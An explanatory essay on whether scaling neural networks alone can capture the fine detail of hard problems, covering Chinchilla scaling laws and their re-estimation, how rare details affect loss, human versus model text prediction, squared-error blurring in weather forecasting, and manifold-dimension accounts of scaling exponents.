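# Whether scaling up neural networks alone can capture the fine-grained structure of hard problems

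## The question and the terms it depends on

In machine learning, scaling means making a neural network bigger and training it on more data with more computing power, without changing the method. Scaling has driven much of the progress in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers disagree about how far it can go. Some skeptics argue that a network of any size will learn the broad structure of a hard problem but miss the details that determine the answer. Defenders of scaling reply that larger networks make fewer errors of this kind and that further growth will remove more of them.

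A small exercise shows the kind of error at issue. A farmer has 40 metres of fence and wants to enclose the largest possible rectangle against a long wall, which serves as the fourth side. Suppose a language model calls the depth of the rectangle x, writes the area as depth times length, finds the maximum correctly and reports a plot of 400 square metres. Its method is right, but it has written the length as 40 − x instead of 40 − 2x, forgetting that two sides of the rectangle run out from the wall. The model's plot, 20 metres by 20, would need 60 metres of fence. The true maximum is 200 square metres, so one wrong coefficient has doubled the result. Current models rarely make this mistake on such a small exercise. The dispute is over whether such errors also go away in problems that are a thousand times longer, or that depend on facts few people have ever written down.

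### Networks, tokens and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The weights and a few similar adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and their count is the usual measure of its size. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. A language model is a network that reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

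Training starts from arbitrary parameters. The network takes in a stretch of real text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program compares these with the token that came next. The program then calculates whether increasing or decreasing each parameter slightly would have made the true token more probable, and adjusts each one a little in that direction. Training repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over billions or trillions of tokens.

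Gradient descent lowers the loss, which is the model's average surprise at the actual next token. The surprise is 1 bit if the model gave that token a probability of one half, 3 bits if it gave one eighth, and zero if it gave one. Many papers use natural logarithms and measure surprise in nats, each about 1.44 bits. In the fence problem, suppose the written solution is 200 tokens long and the model divides its probability evenly between the right coefficient and the wrong one. The even split adds 1 bit of surprise at one token, or 0.005 bits per token over the whole solution. A second model that gave the right coefficient a probability of one would have almost the same loss, but it would get the answer right every time instead of half the time.

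### The scaling law

How loss depends on size is an empirical matter. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It should equal the entropy of the text, the part of its unpredictability that no amount of knowledge removes, such as whether an author will write "the field" or "the enclosure". The second term is the penalty for having a finite network, even a perfectly trained one. The third is the penalty for finite training on a finite sample. The exponents α and β set how fast each penalty shrinks.

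This work led to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It used the same computing budget as Gopher, an older model four times its size, and outperformed it on a wide range of tests. So a higher parameter count does not by itself mean more progress along the curve, and any claim about scaling has to cover both parameters (N) and training tokens (D).

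The published constants turned out to be off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted them again. They traced the discrepancy to rounded exponents and to an optimiser that had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. Putting Chinchilla's N and D into the formula with each set of constants gives these values, in nats per token:

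| | Original constants, unrounded (2022) | Re-estimated constants (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Constants A, α | 406.4, 0.3392 | 482.01, 0.3478 |
| Constants B, β | 410.7, 0.2849 | 2085.43, 0.3658 |
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for finite training | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The two fits give nearly the same total loss (1.97 nats is about 2.85 bits). They differ in how much of it a better model could still remove, which is about 0.23 nats with the old constants and 0.16 with the new. Any learnable detail that Chinchilla missed must be in that remainder. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for the floor alone, about a fifth of the smaller figure. Any argument from the loss that a model has captured nearly everything, or that much is still missing, therefore depends on an estimate from a curve fit.

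There is also some doubt about how far the formula holds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined its practical advice, to grow parameters and data in equal proportion, and found that it held up. The formula is less successful at forecasting loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but when fitted to smaller runs, it predicts larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute widens. A rival formula in *Skaling* (2026) had smaller errors in most comparisons. These results make long extrapolations less reliable than the smooth curve makes them look, but they don't suggest that loss stops falling.

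### What counts as detail, and as a hard problem

Fine-grained structure is the detail that a correct answer depends on but a coarse description of the problem leaves out. It comes in at least four kinds, and a network could capture one kind well and another poorly.

Rare facts are the simplest kind of fine-grained structure. The birthplace of a minor official, or an option in a little-used software library, may appear in only a handful of documents among billions. A network has to be trained on such a fact and then retain it.

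Exact rules are different because many examples may be available, and the difficulty is extracting the right generalisation from them. In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, Joar Skalse imagines a child who has memorised that anything times 0 is 0, that anything times 1 is itself, and that a single digit times 11 is that digit written twice. The child may do decently on a test without knowing how to multiply.

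A third kind is a long chain of dependent steps. Each step in a proof or a large program may be easy, but it relies on the earlier ones, so an early mistake carries through to the end.

The last kind of fine-grained structure is small-scale detail in images and physical fields, such as the narrow band of heavy rain that a weather map smooths away. World Labs, which builds interactive video generators, has said that its own product and Google's Genie 3 both have this problem. The AI publication Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that the generated cities can look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive through them.

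A hard problem here means one where a small local error spoils the whole answer. This has little to do with how clever a person must be to solve it, so the fence exercise counts as hard even though it is easy to do. Summarising a novel mostly does not count, since a summary that misnames one minor character is still useful.

### Three readings of "alone"

Whether scaling "alone" can capture such detail depends on what "alone" excludes. The strictest reading allows only more parameters, data and compute, with the architecture, the objective and the kind of data held fixed. A looser reading also allows longer reasoning and reinforcement learning. The model writes out a chain of thought, intermediate steps that it can read back before it answers, and further training rewards it for correct answers. Transformer describes the usual form of that training, in which the model attempts tasks with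 clear correct answers, such as coding problems or proofs, and is rewarded when a program verifies its result. The loosest reading allows any system built mainly of neural networks, even if it also uses a search procedure, external memory or a calculator.

Whether a neural network can multiply two twenty-digit numbers can depend on how it is allowed to work. If it must answer immediately, it has only one forward pass, a single run through a fixed number of layers, for each token, and it may fail at any size anyone can afford. The same model might succeed if it has learned to write out the partial products, and with a calculator the problem is trivial. People who assume different conditions can therefore give different answers without contradicting each other, and some of the public argument about scaling seems to be of this kind.

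People can disagree about what counts as "the same recipe." Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists the landmarks that led to present models: neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer architecture in 2017, training from human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. Someone who takes the recipe to be the transformer trained on text will count chain of thought as an addition, while someone who takes it to be deep learning will see a single method that has been growing for fifteen years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, raised the same difficulty in a conversation with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025). He noted that labs now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, but said he would hesitate to call that scaling, because finding a more productive way to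 use compute is different from using more of it.

### The two arguments

The sceptical argument draws on several authors, few of whom would sign all of it.

1. Training lowers an average, and common patterns account for most of the reduction. Even Gwern Branwen, the independent writer whose essay made the best-known case for scaling, took seriously the worry that a network would keep absorbing surface features and never get to anything deeper.
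2. The details that decide a hard problem are rare, exact or many steps deep, so errors in them barely show in the average.
3. More parameters and data shrink the gaps in what a network knows without closing them. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net, and that a net has holes however densely one weaves it.
4. Text and money run out before the gaps become small enough to ignore. Skalse presses this point, and Sutskever agrees that the data are finite.
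5. In a hard problem, one gap in the wrong place is enough. Scale alone therefore leaves such problems unreliable.

The economist Joshua Gans has given the third premise a mathematical form. According to the economics site Econlib, scale in his 2026 model is the density of known points in a landscape of knowledge. Greater density narrows the average gap between points and raises average quality, but surprising local failures remain. Users also fare worse than the average gap suggests, because a question is more likely to land in a wide gap than in a narrow one. The conclusion depends on this picture of knowledge, though. If a network learns a rule that covers a whole region, the distance between known points there stops mattering.

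The scaling reply starts from exactly that possibility.

1. Loss falls in a regular way as parameters and data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues measured this, and most sceptics grant it.
2. Common patterns come first, so the reducible loss that remains consists more and more of details. This is the argument of Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that the last bits are the deepest.
3. Where cases are numerous enough, storing them one by one takes more capacity than representing the rule behind them, so lowering the loss eventually favours the rule. Gwern's example is arithmetic, of which the internet holds far too many instances for a network to memorise.
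4. The fall continues far enough at sizes people can build. Scale alone therefore reaches the details that hard problems need.

Both sides agree that details contribute little to the loss. They disagree about whether a network learns details one at a time or learns what generates them, and about whether an affordable amount of scaling is enough. The answer to the first question may well depend on the kind of detail, since a multiplication rule generates unlimited cases but no rule generates an official's birthplace.

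### Who holds what

Gwern calls the boldest form of the reply the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that, given an architecture that scales, simply training ever larger networks will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data. The weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind in 2020, holds that researchers must first find the right algorithm for each component of intelligence and can then scale each one. Gwern's own picture of what would follow GPT-3 was a transformer a hundred times larger inside an agent that also learns by reinforcement and plans ahead, which goes beyond scaling in the strict sense. According to an editorial note of October 2025 on the page, this is roughly what happened.

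*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* collects arguments that scaling is not enough, though Skalse says the post is not a statement of his own view. It disputes the argument that predicting the next word well enough would solve any AI problem, since any question can be posed as text to complete, and that scaling will get there because prediction improves smoothly with scale, to at least human level. GPT-1 already beat people at predicting the next word, yet it could hardly answer questions. Defenders must therefore claim either that performance will climb far beyond human level or that a network near its limit will contain all the machinery of intelligence. Skalse doubts that either follows. Given unlimited data, a lookup table would also reach any level of performance, so the argument has to hold for practical quantities. Methods that make some progress on a problem also often cannot solve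 it. Decision trees, for example, reach 45% accuracy on a standard image-recognition test but have no route to 99%. Skalse also includes an older argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor that thought needs a language-like structure that networks lack.

Most of these writers are arguing about human-level intelligence in general, a broader question than whether networks can capture fine detail, so their positions apply here only in part. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, is the clearest example. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy reports in *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026). According to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he grants that they have enormous memory and powers of retrieval but denies that they invent new solutions.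 He is hardly complaining that present models lack detail, since his proposed replacement, an architecture called JEPA, is designed to discard much of the fine detail in its input and predict an abstract summary instead of each word or pixel. JEPA is itself a neural network, so although LeCun rejects scale alone on the strict reading, he accepts something like it on the loosest.

Richard Sutton's objection to scaling language models concerns the source of their data. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argued that general methods that exploit computation keep beating methods that build in human knowledge, and many people cite it in favour of scaling these models. But Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, so they have no ground truth to correct themselves against. He expects systems that learn from experience to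 overtake them. When Patel brought up models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics is a matter of computing consequences, whereas the empirical world has to be learned. His objection therefore doesn't cover a good deal of exact, detailed work.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, answered the title question of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* with "Probably so" in an earlier round of a debate with Alexander. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a middle position, and *Transformer* quotes him as giving roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing.

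Of the recent sceptics, Sutskever comes closest to the complaint about detail. He does not think that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he considers it obvious that models generalise far worse than people do. In the interview with Patel, he gives the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug. When the programmer asks it to fix that one, it brings back the first, and the two can alternate indefinitely. Sutskever was puzzled that systems could do this and still score so well on difficult tests. He guessed that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused, or that labs might choose training tasks with the tests in mind, producing models that fail to generalise beyond them.

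## What the training objective rewards, from common patterns to rare details

The scaling reply depends on the claim that once a network has learned all the easy patterns, it can lower its loss further only by modelling what the text is about. Gwern gives the fullest version of this argument, as the story of one network in training. His figures, which are in bits per character rather than per token, are illustrations based on watching small networks learn to predict text one character at a time.

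| What the network has learned | Loss, bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How often each letter and the space occur | about 5 |
| Which words exist, punctuation, plurals | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to appear together | under 3 |
| Word order, so that sentences begin to make sense | about 2 |
| Pronouns and genre, so that short passages sound human | 1–2 |
| Gwern's figure for human prediction | 0.7 |

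The network first learns how common each letter is, and it learns this quickly because every character in the data is an example. Spelling takes longer because any particular word may be missing from a dozen samples. The network then learns associations, such as that a text that mentions Jefferson will probably mention Washington. Later, it learns that Jefferson was president after Washington. Gwern notes that older methods that count short sequences of words fall behind around this point. They can store longer and longer snippets, but they can't keep track of an open bracket or quotation mark.

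Pronouns are harder. Gwern imagines a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Any human reader would notice if the sentence had "he" instead, yet a network that picks between the two at random loses only one bit. Consistency over longer passages reduces the loss even less. A network may describe someone as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead, but Gwern estimates that such errors add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Reasoning about the world comes last, which is why Gwern says that "the last bits are deepest." Examples include predicting that ice cream in a freezer will freeze rather than melt, and following a dozen dinner guests who are all scheming against each other.

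### The arithmetic of a rare detail

The sentence about Janelle is 73 characters long, so saving one bit on the pronoun saves about 0.014 bits per character. Most sentences involve no such choice, so the average saving over ordinary text is smaller.

Learning a rare fact reduces the average loss even less. Suppose a model gives the correct birthplace of a minor official a probability of 1 in 1,024, while a better model gives it a probability close to one. The better model saves 10 bits whenever the birthplace comes up. If that happens once in ten million tokens, the average saving is 0.000001 bits per token.

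This supports the defenders, because the details a good model still has to learn are of this size. According to the re-estimated scaling law, more parameters and training could have lowered Chinchilla's loss by about 0.16 nats per token, or 0.23 bits, which is the combined effect of some 230,000 such facts. But it also supports the sceptics, because nobody could tell from the loss whether a model had learned any particular fact. The standard error on the floor of the curve is 0.03 nats, more than the combined effect of 40,000 of these facts.

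The average is tiny because the fact is rare, but the correction is strong each time the fact appears. In next-token training, the correction that raises the true token's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave it, so at 1 in 1,024 the correction is almost at full strength. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would contain this fact 140,000 times, which is plenty to learn from. A fact ten thousand times rarer would appear only 14 times, and the parameters would keep changing for unrelated reasons between appearances, so the sceptical worry about weak signals becomes serious for facts that rare.

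A detail can be among the last things a model learns without being deep. The official's birthplace is an example, since knowing it takes no reasoning. Gwern comes close to conceding this. He writes that the rarest problems may offer too few examples for anything better than memorising the answer, and that general methods are worth learning for problems in the middle of the range, which resemble each other without being alike. He also compares the last bits to the few decisions in a life that can put someone in jail, out of millions that hardly matter. The comparison is a good reason to care about small improvements in loss, but it doesn't show that training will produce the improvements people care about.

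There is some direct evidence for the order of learning. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and measured its loss at intervals during training, separating predictions made with little preceding text from those made with a lot. The loss soon settled near its final value when the model had little context, but improved much more slowly when it had a lot. They also tested three published models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. On ordinary web text, predictions kept improving as the models read further into a document, out to about 10,000 characters with no sign of a plateau. On poems, the improvement seemed to level off.

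Text contains long-range information, and a network learns to use it late, as Gwern's account predicts. It is less clear whether using it takes anything deep, since a model might simply form a better and better idea of a document's topic and style. Scheibner and colleagues point out that this explanation would require words to be very predictable once the topic and style were known.

In the same study, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly once they had more than a thousand characters of context, but the models differed a good deal with fewer than a hundred. The training loss averages over thousands of tokens per document, so the opening characters contribute little to it. A model can therefore compress long texts well and still miss some of the local structure that spelling and grammar should provide. It can fail to fully learn even a simple, common pattern if that pattern has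 little effect on the average.

### People against models

Gwern's argument sets human-level text prediction as the target. He assumed that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character and asked how anyone could deny that a model that did as well had understanding. In a footnote, he admitted that it was hard to say how networks compared with people on the same text. His best guess in 2020 was that GPT-3's error was about twice a human's, and that closing the gap by scaling alone might take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute.

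The figure of 0.7 looks low compared with the results of experiments on people. In 1951 Claude Shannon had one subject, apparently his wife, guess the next letter of a text, and got an upper bound of 1.3 bits per character. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) repeated the test online with 683 people and sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Participants guessed each character until they were right, and the number of guesses gave bounds on how unpredictable it was. From 172,954 predictions, the lowest upper bound measured directly was 1.41 bits, with about 70 characters of context. Extrapolating to unlimited context lowered it to 1.22.

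Model losses per token must be converted to bits per character before they can be compared with these numbers. *LLMZip* (2023) does this by dividing the bits per token by the average number of characters per token. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a model loss of 2.56 nats per token, or 3.69 bits, which is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 2.85 bits per token would be between 0.57 and 0.71 bits per character if its tokens averaged four to five characters, as they do for the models that Scheibner and colleagues tested. By that rough conversion, Chinchilla had already reached Gwern's target in 2022.

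The comparison is too loose to be conclusive. The texts differ, and Ren and colleagues put theirs in capitals and removed everything except letters and spaces. Their participants also saw at most one sentence, while a model may have thousands of words of context. A fair test has to give people and models the same text and task.

*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* includes the reply that networks passed people at next-token prediction long ago. The evidence comes from two tests in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022). In the first, 60 people guessed each next token in random passages of web text, seeing the right answer after each guess. They got 29% of 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a model about a thousandth of its size, beat every participant.

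Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which takes about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may come from tokens, which often split words in ways people find unnatural. The gap shrank considerably when the team kept only whole-word tokens, but this also removed many rare names, on which models may have an unfair advantage.

Models are trained to assign a probability to every possible next token, not just to guess the most likely one, but nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. The second test instead showed people a passage with two candidate tokens, one from the original text and one generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Participants chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the real one. With enough of these answers, the team could estimate the probability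 people gave the true token. Since all probabilities add up to one, a person who thinks the alternatives together are three times as likely as the true token must give the true token a probability of one quarter. The team sampled plausible alternatives instead of asking about all of them, and weighted the answers to correct for the sampling.

People did worse than GPT-2 small on this test too. This result is weaker than the first because it covers only 120 pairs of passage and true token, and because people who are bad at stating probabilities score poorly even if they are good at predicting text. Some participants also found the scoring confusing. However, the sampling error tended to make people look better than they were. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that human loss is high but do not claim to have measured it precisely.

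They also traced the source of the older, higher estimates of human ability. Gwern based his guess partly on one widely quoted figure, a human perplexity of 12. (Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits, so 12 means a loss of about 3.6 bits per word.) The researchers who produced that figure arrived at it without asking anyone to predict text. They had people rate how human various sentences sounded, fitted a curve relating the ratings to the perplexity of some weak models, and extended the curve far beyond the data.

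Neither test included GPT-1, so the claim that it beat people goes slightly beyond the evidence. The claim is probably still true, because GPT-Neo-125M is about the same size.

### What is left of the argument

People are worse than language models at predicting the next word, mainly because of memory. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) draws on psychology, where researchers use language models to predict how long people take to read each word. Until around 2022, better models matched human reading times better. The relation then reversed, because the newest models assigned high probability to words that surprised human readers.

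Oh and Linzen attribute this to models' long-term and short-term memory. From long-term memory, a model can recall that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, which many readers don't know. A child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, and models can sometimes memorise a passage after seeing it a few times. In short-term memory, a model can hold every name in a long Russian novel exactly. The evidence on long-term memory is still only correlational, but it is consistent with this explanation: proper names were much more predictable to models than to people, and the difference was greater for larger models.

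This explains how GPT-3 could beat people at prediction while reasoning worse than they did. Suppose that in a passage of 1,000 tokens, a model saves one bit over a human reader at each of 100 names, dates and repeated phrases, then loses eight bits at the token where the conclusion of an argument appears. The model's total loss is 92 bits lower than the human's, even though only the human has followed the argument. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly notes that models' wider stored knowledge may confound the comparison with humans, and that a good next-token predictor may still be a poor planner.

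A model that matches the average human loss therefore hasn't necessarily reached human-level ability. Gwern sets a stricter standard: the model must predict as well as a person on every string of text. A model that met this standard could not make up for weaker reasoning by knowing more facts. But an average loss can't show that a model has met it, because a shortfall on a few strings barely changes the average.

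Skalse's reply doesn't change the direction in which training pushes the model. In the example, the model's lead on names doesn't cancel the eight bits it could still remove from its loss by following the argument, and training rewards any change to the parameters that recovers them. But the reply does show that nobody can infer from human performance how much further the loss must fall before the reasoning is sound. That is a serious problem for predicting whether scale alone will get there in practice. Gwern himself raised the possibility that getting enough signal to learn such things might take more text than exists.

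### The order of the dataset

How soon a model learns a given kind of detail depends on the dataset. Next-token training weights every token equally, whether it is a coefficient in a calculation or a film star's middle name. A broad web crawl contains far more celebrity gossip and examples of forum house styles than advanced mathematics, so a network trained on it should learn many details of the gossip and the house styles before it gets far with the mathematics, even if its developers care only about mathematics.

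Models learn the details of mathematics late because mathematics is rare in the data, not because it is harder to predict, so adding more of it would let a network of the same size learn them sooner. A textbook proof may confuse most human readers, but its wording is fairly regular, and a model that can follow the argument can predict most of the text. An ordinary blog can be harder to predict, because the writer may wander off the subject or mention friends whom no other page has named, and no amount of training makes those names predictable.

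Enlarging a network is like widening a telescope's aperture, and training it longer is like lengthening the exposure. Both bring out fainter objects, but neither changes where the telescope points. Developers who scale up a model on web text get a more detailed picture of web text, including its mathematics, but the improvement on mathematics may be slow.

Even the more detailed picture depends on several conditions:

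- The objective has to keep rewarding further detail and leave no shortcut that lowers the loss without it.
- The data must contain learnable patterns at many levels of rarity. A record of tosses of a biased coin fails, because the only thing to learn is the bias and the rest is noise.
- The architecture must be able to represent the patterns, and the corrections from training have to reach all its layers without fading or blowing up.
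- The optimiser and its settings must stay stable as the network grows.
- The hardware and software have to work at that size. If a bug lets a trace of the next token leak into the input, a small network may never find it, while a large one can learn to exploit it and stop learning anything else.

When a larger network brings no improvement, any of these conditions could have failed. Unless someone has found out which one did, the result is weak evidence against scaling in general. A success is also limited evidence, because it applies only to the objective and data used.

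A network can do well on its training objective without learning the finer structure of a problem. In Gwern's example, a network trained to label pictures as dogs or cats can learn to recognise each animal separately without ever representing what they share as domesticated, four-legged predators. The task doesn't penalise this omission. Once the network gets the labels right, it has little more to learn from the objective, however large it is. Text prediction has no such early stopping point, which is one reason scaling has worked so well there.

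### Squared error and the smeared weather front

Some objectives go further than ignoring detail and actively reward a network for removing it. Squared error, a very common choice for predicting quantities such as temperature or rainfall, is the clearest case. Let Y be the outcome, f the forecast, and m the mean of Y given everything the network knows. Since Y − f is the sum of Y − m and m − f, the expected squared error is

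$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(Y-m)^2] + (m-f)^2$$

with every expectation taken given what the network knows. The cross term, 2(m − f) times the expected value of Y − m, vanishes because Y − m averages zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast. The second is smallest, at zero, when f equals m. So the best possible forecast is the conditional mean, even if the mean itself is something that never happens.

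Suppose a weather front will drop 20 millimetres of rain on one of two neighbouring districts, with equal probability, and leave the other dry. Forecasting 10 millimetres for both gives the lowest expected squared error. The forecast is off by 10 in each district, for a total squared error of 200. Forecasting 20 millimetres for one district and zero for the other gives a total squared error of zero half the time and 800 the other half, an average of 400. The even forecast has half the expected squared error, although it is certain to be wrong in both districts.

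A larger network may narrow the range of possible paths for the front by using clues in the current state of the atmosphere that a smaller one misses. But even a perfect network would smear its forecast across the paths that remain possible.

The loss used for text works differently. Let p be the true probabilities of the next token and q the model's. The expected surprise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log q] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

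where H(p) is the entropy of the text at that point and the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when q equals p. The best output is therefore the whole distribution. A model uncertain between "field" and "enclosure" gives each a probability of one half, and when it writes, it picks one of them. It never has to produce a word halfway between. The first premise of the sceptical argument, that training lowers an average, applies to both losses, but the consequences are different. Squared error averages the possible outcomes and so erases the detail. Next-token training averages only the penalties, so a rare detail gets little weight but stays intact.

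Weather forecasting shows the first kind of damage. According to *GenCast* (2023), which introduced a Google DeepMind weather model of that name, most earlier machine-learned models were trained on squared error and tended to produce blurry forecasts, especially at longer lead times. The derivation predicts this, since uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast. Forecasters had tried the traditional remedy of running the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions, but it did not cure the blurring. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) develops a more refined way to choose those starting conditions, but reports that its forecasts still drift towards the mean as the unperturbed forecast does.

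GenCast uses a different objective. It is trained to represent the joint distribution of the weather across the whole map at the next time step, given the previous two. To make a forecast, it starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a specific weather state remains. It then uses that state as input for the next step, twelve hours later, and continues for up to fifteen days. Repeating the process with fresh noise gives a different forecast, and a set of forecasts shows the range of possible weather. In the example of the two districts, about half the forecasts would put 20 millimetres in the first and half in the second. Each forecast is sharp, but averaging them would again smear the rain across both districts.

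GenCast drifts less towards the mean because it draws a new sample at every twelve-hour step. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which uses GenCast as the baseline for its own model, describes GenCast as the first probabilistic machine-learned model to significantly outperform ENS, the leading conventional ensemble forecast, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The comparison is not perfectly direct because the two systems were scored against different reconstructions of the actual weather.

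The new objective restored sharp detail, which a larger model trained on the old one could not have done. The uncertainty remains, so any single GenCast forecast may show a sharp front in the wrong district, and a forecaster needs the whole set of forecasts to see how likely that is.

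## How much more size each gain in detail costs

Skalse's lookup table stores every passage in its training data along with the token that came next. For a stored passage, it returns the recorded next token, or picks among several in proportion to how often each occurred. For any other passage, it gives every token the same probability. Even this table could reach any level of performance given unlimited data, so showing that language models could do the same proves very little.

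The table fails in practice because it improves too slowly as it grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible passages of ten tokens, and each extra token multiplies that number by 50,000. Most of these passages are gibberish, but the number of meaningful ones also grows far faster than anyone can collect text. A network has to improve much faster with size than the table does, and the case for scaling depends on how much faster.

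A good rate also has to last. Skalse also imagines a scientist who proposes to reach the moon by ladder, because a ladder's height grows in direct proportion to the material used. That rate is excellent, but it won't hold all the way to the moon. A defender of scaling therefore needs to explain where the rate comes from, to judge how long it will last.

### Cutting a surface into cells

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed such an account in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. Data usually vary in far fewer independent ways than the number of values used to record them. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but a few dozen numbers for pose, lighting, expression and so on might determine most of what matters. The number of independent ways the data vary is called the intrinsic dimension, d. The data lie on a d-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the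 much larger space of possible inputs.

Suppose that a network with N parameters cuts this surface into about N cells and makes a simple prediction in each. If the surface is a cube with sides of length 1 and each cell has width s, then the number of cells is

$$N = s^{-d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = N^{-1/d}.$$

The next step is to work out the error inside a cell. If the network predicts a constant there, a smooth function will differ from it by an amount proportional to s, and the squared error will be proportional to s². If the network predicts a straight slope, only the function's curvature is left over. The difference is then proportional to s², and the squared error to s⁴. Networks built from ReLUs, a very common type of unit, compute functions made of straight pieces, so the second case applies:

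$$L_{\text{reducible}} \propto s^4 = N^{-4/d}.$$

The exponent is the same for next-token prediction, because the reducible part of its loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is proportional to the square of the gap between predicted and true probabilities when that gap is small.

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2<sup>d/4</sup> times as many parameters, and halving the width of the cells takes 2<sup>d</sup> times as many.

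| Intrinsic dimension | Exponent | Parameters needed to halve the reducible loss | Parameters needed to halve the cell width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 times | 16 times |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 times | 256 times |
| 20 | 0.2 | 32 times | about 1 million times |
| 40 | 0.1 | 1,024 times | about 1 trillion times |

The last column shows that fine detail improves slowly as the loss falls. Because the loss depends on the fourth power of the cell width, halving the loss makes the cells only 16% narrower. On this account, a larger network could do much better on average and still miss nearly all the small features that a smaller one missed. However, the calculation assumes that all cells are the same size, and a network can devote more of its capacity to regions where the function changes quickly.

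Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. If D training examples are scattered over the surface, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest example is proportional to D<sup>−1/d</sup>, which again gives an exponent proportional to 1/d. They call this the resolution-limited regime.

They also identified a variance-limited regime, in which the network's size stays fixed while the data grow very large. There the exponent is 1, so doubling the data halves the gap between the network's performance and the best it could do with unlimited data. Closing that gap adds no detail that the network is too small to represent.

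### How well the account fits

The account works well on artificial problems. Sharma and Kaplan made random "teacher" networks whose outputs depended on between 2 and 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of various sizes to imitate them. They estimated the intrinsic dimension separately, from the distances between neighbouring activation patterns inside the students. As the students got larger, their loss fell at a rate that closely matched the one predicted from that dimension.

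One variation gave a more hopeful result for scaling. When a teacher added up three separate functions of three inputs each, the problem had nine dimensions, but the students improved at the rate expected for three. A network can model the parts separately and add the results at the end. The network size needed then depends on the largest part that can't be split further, which may have far fewer inputs than the whole problem.

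The theory fits language less well. OpenAI measured an exponent of 0.076 for language models, which implies a dimension d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. This is consistent with their theory, which treats 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent because a function with simple structure can be easier to learn than a generic one. But it isn't a successful prediction, since the measured dimension implies slower improvement with size than OpenAI found. For tokens taken from a single passage, they found a dimension of only about 7, which suggests that one number may not describe the data very well.

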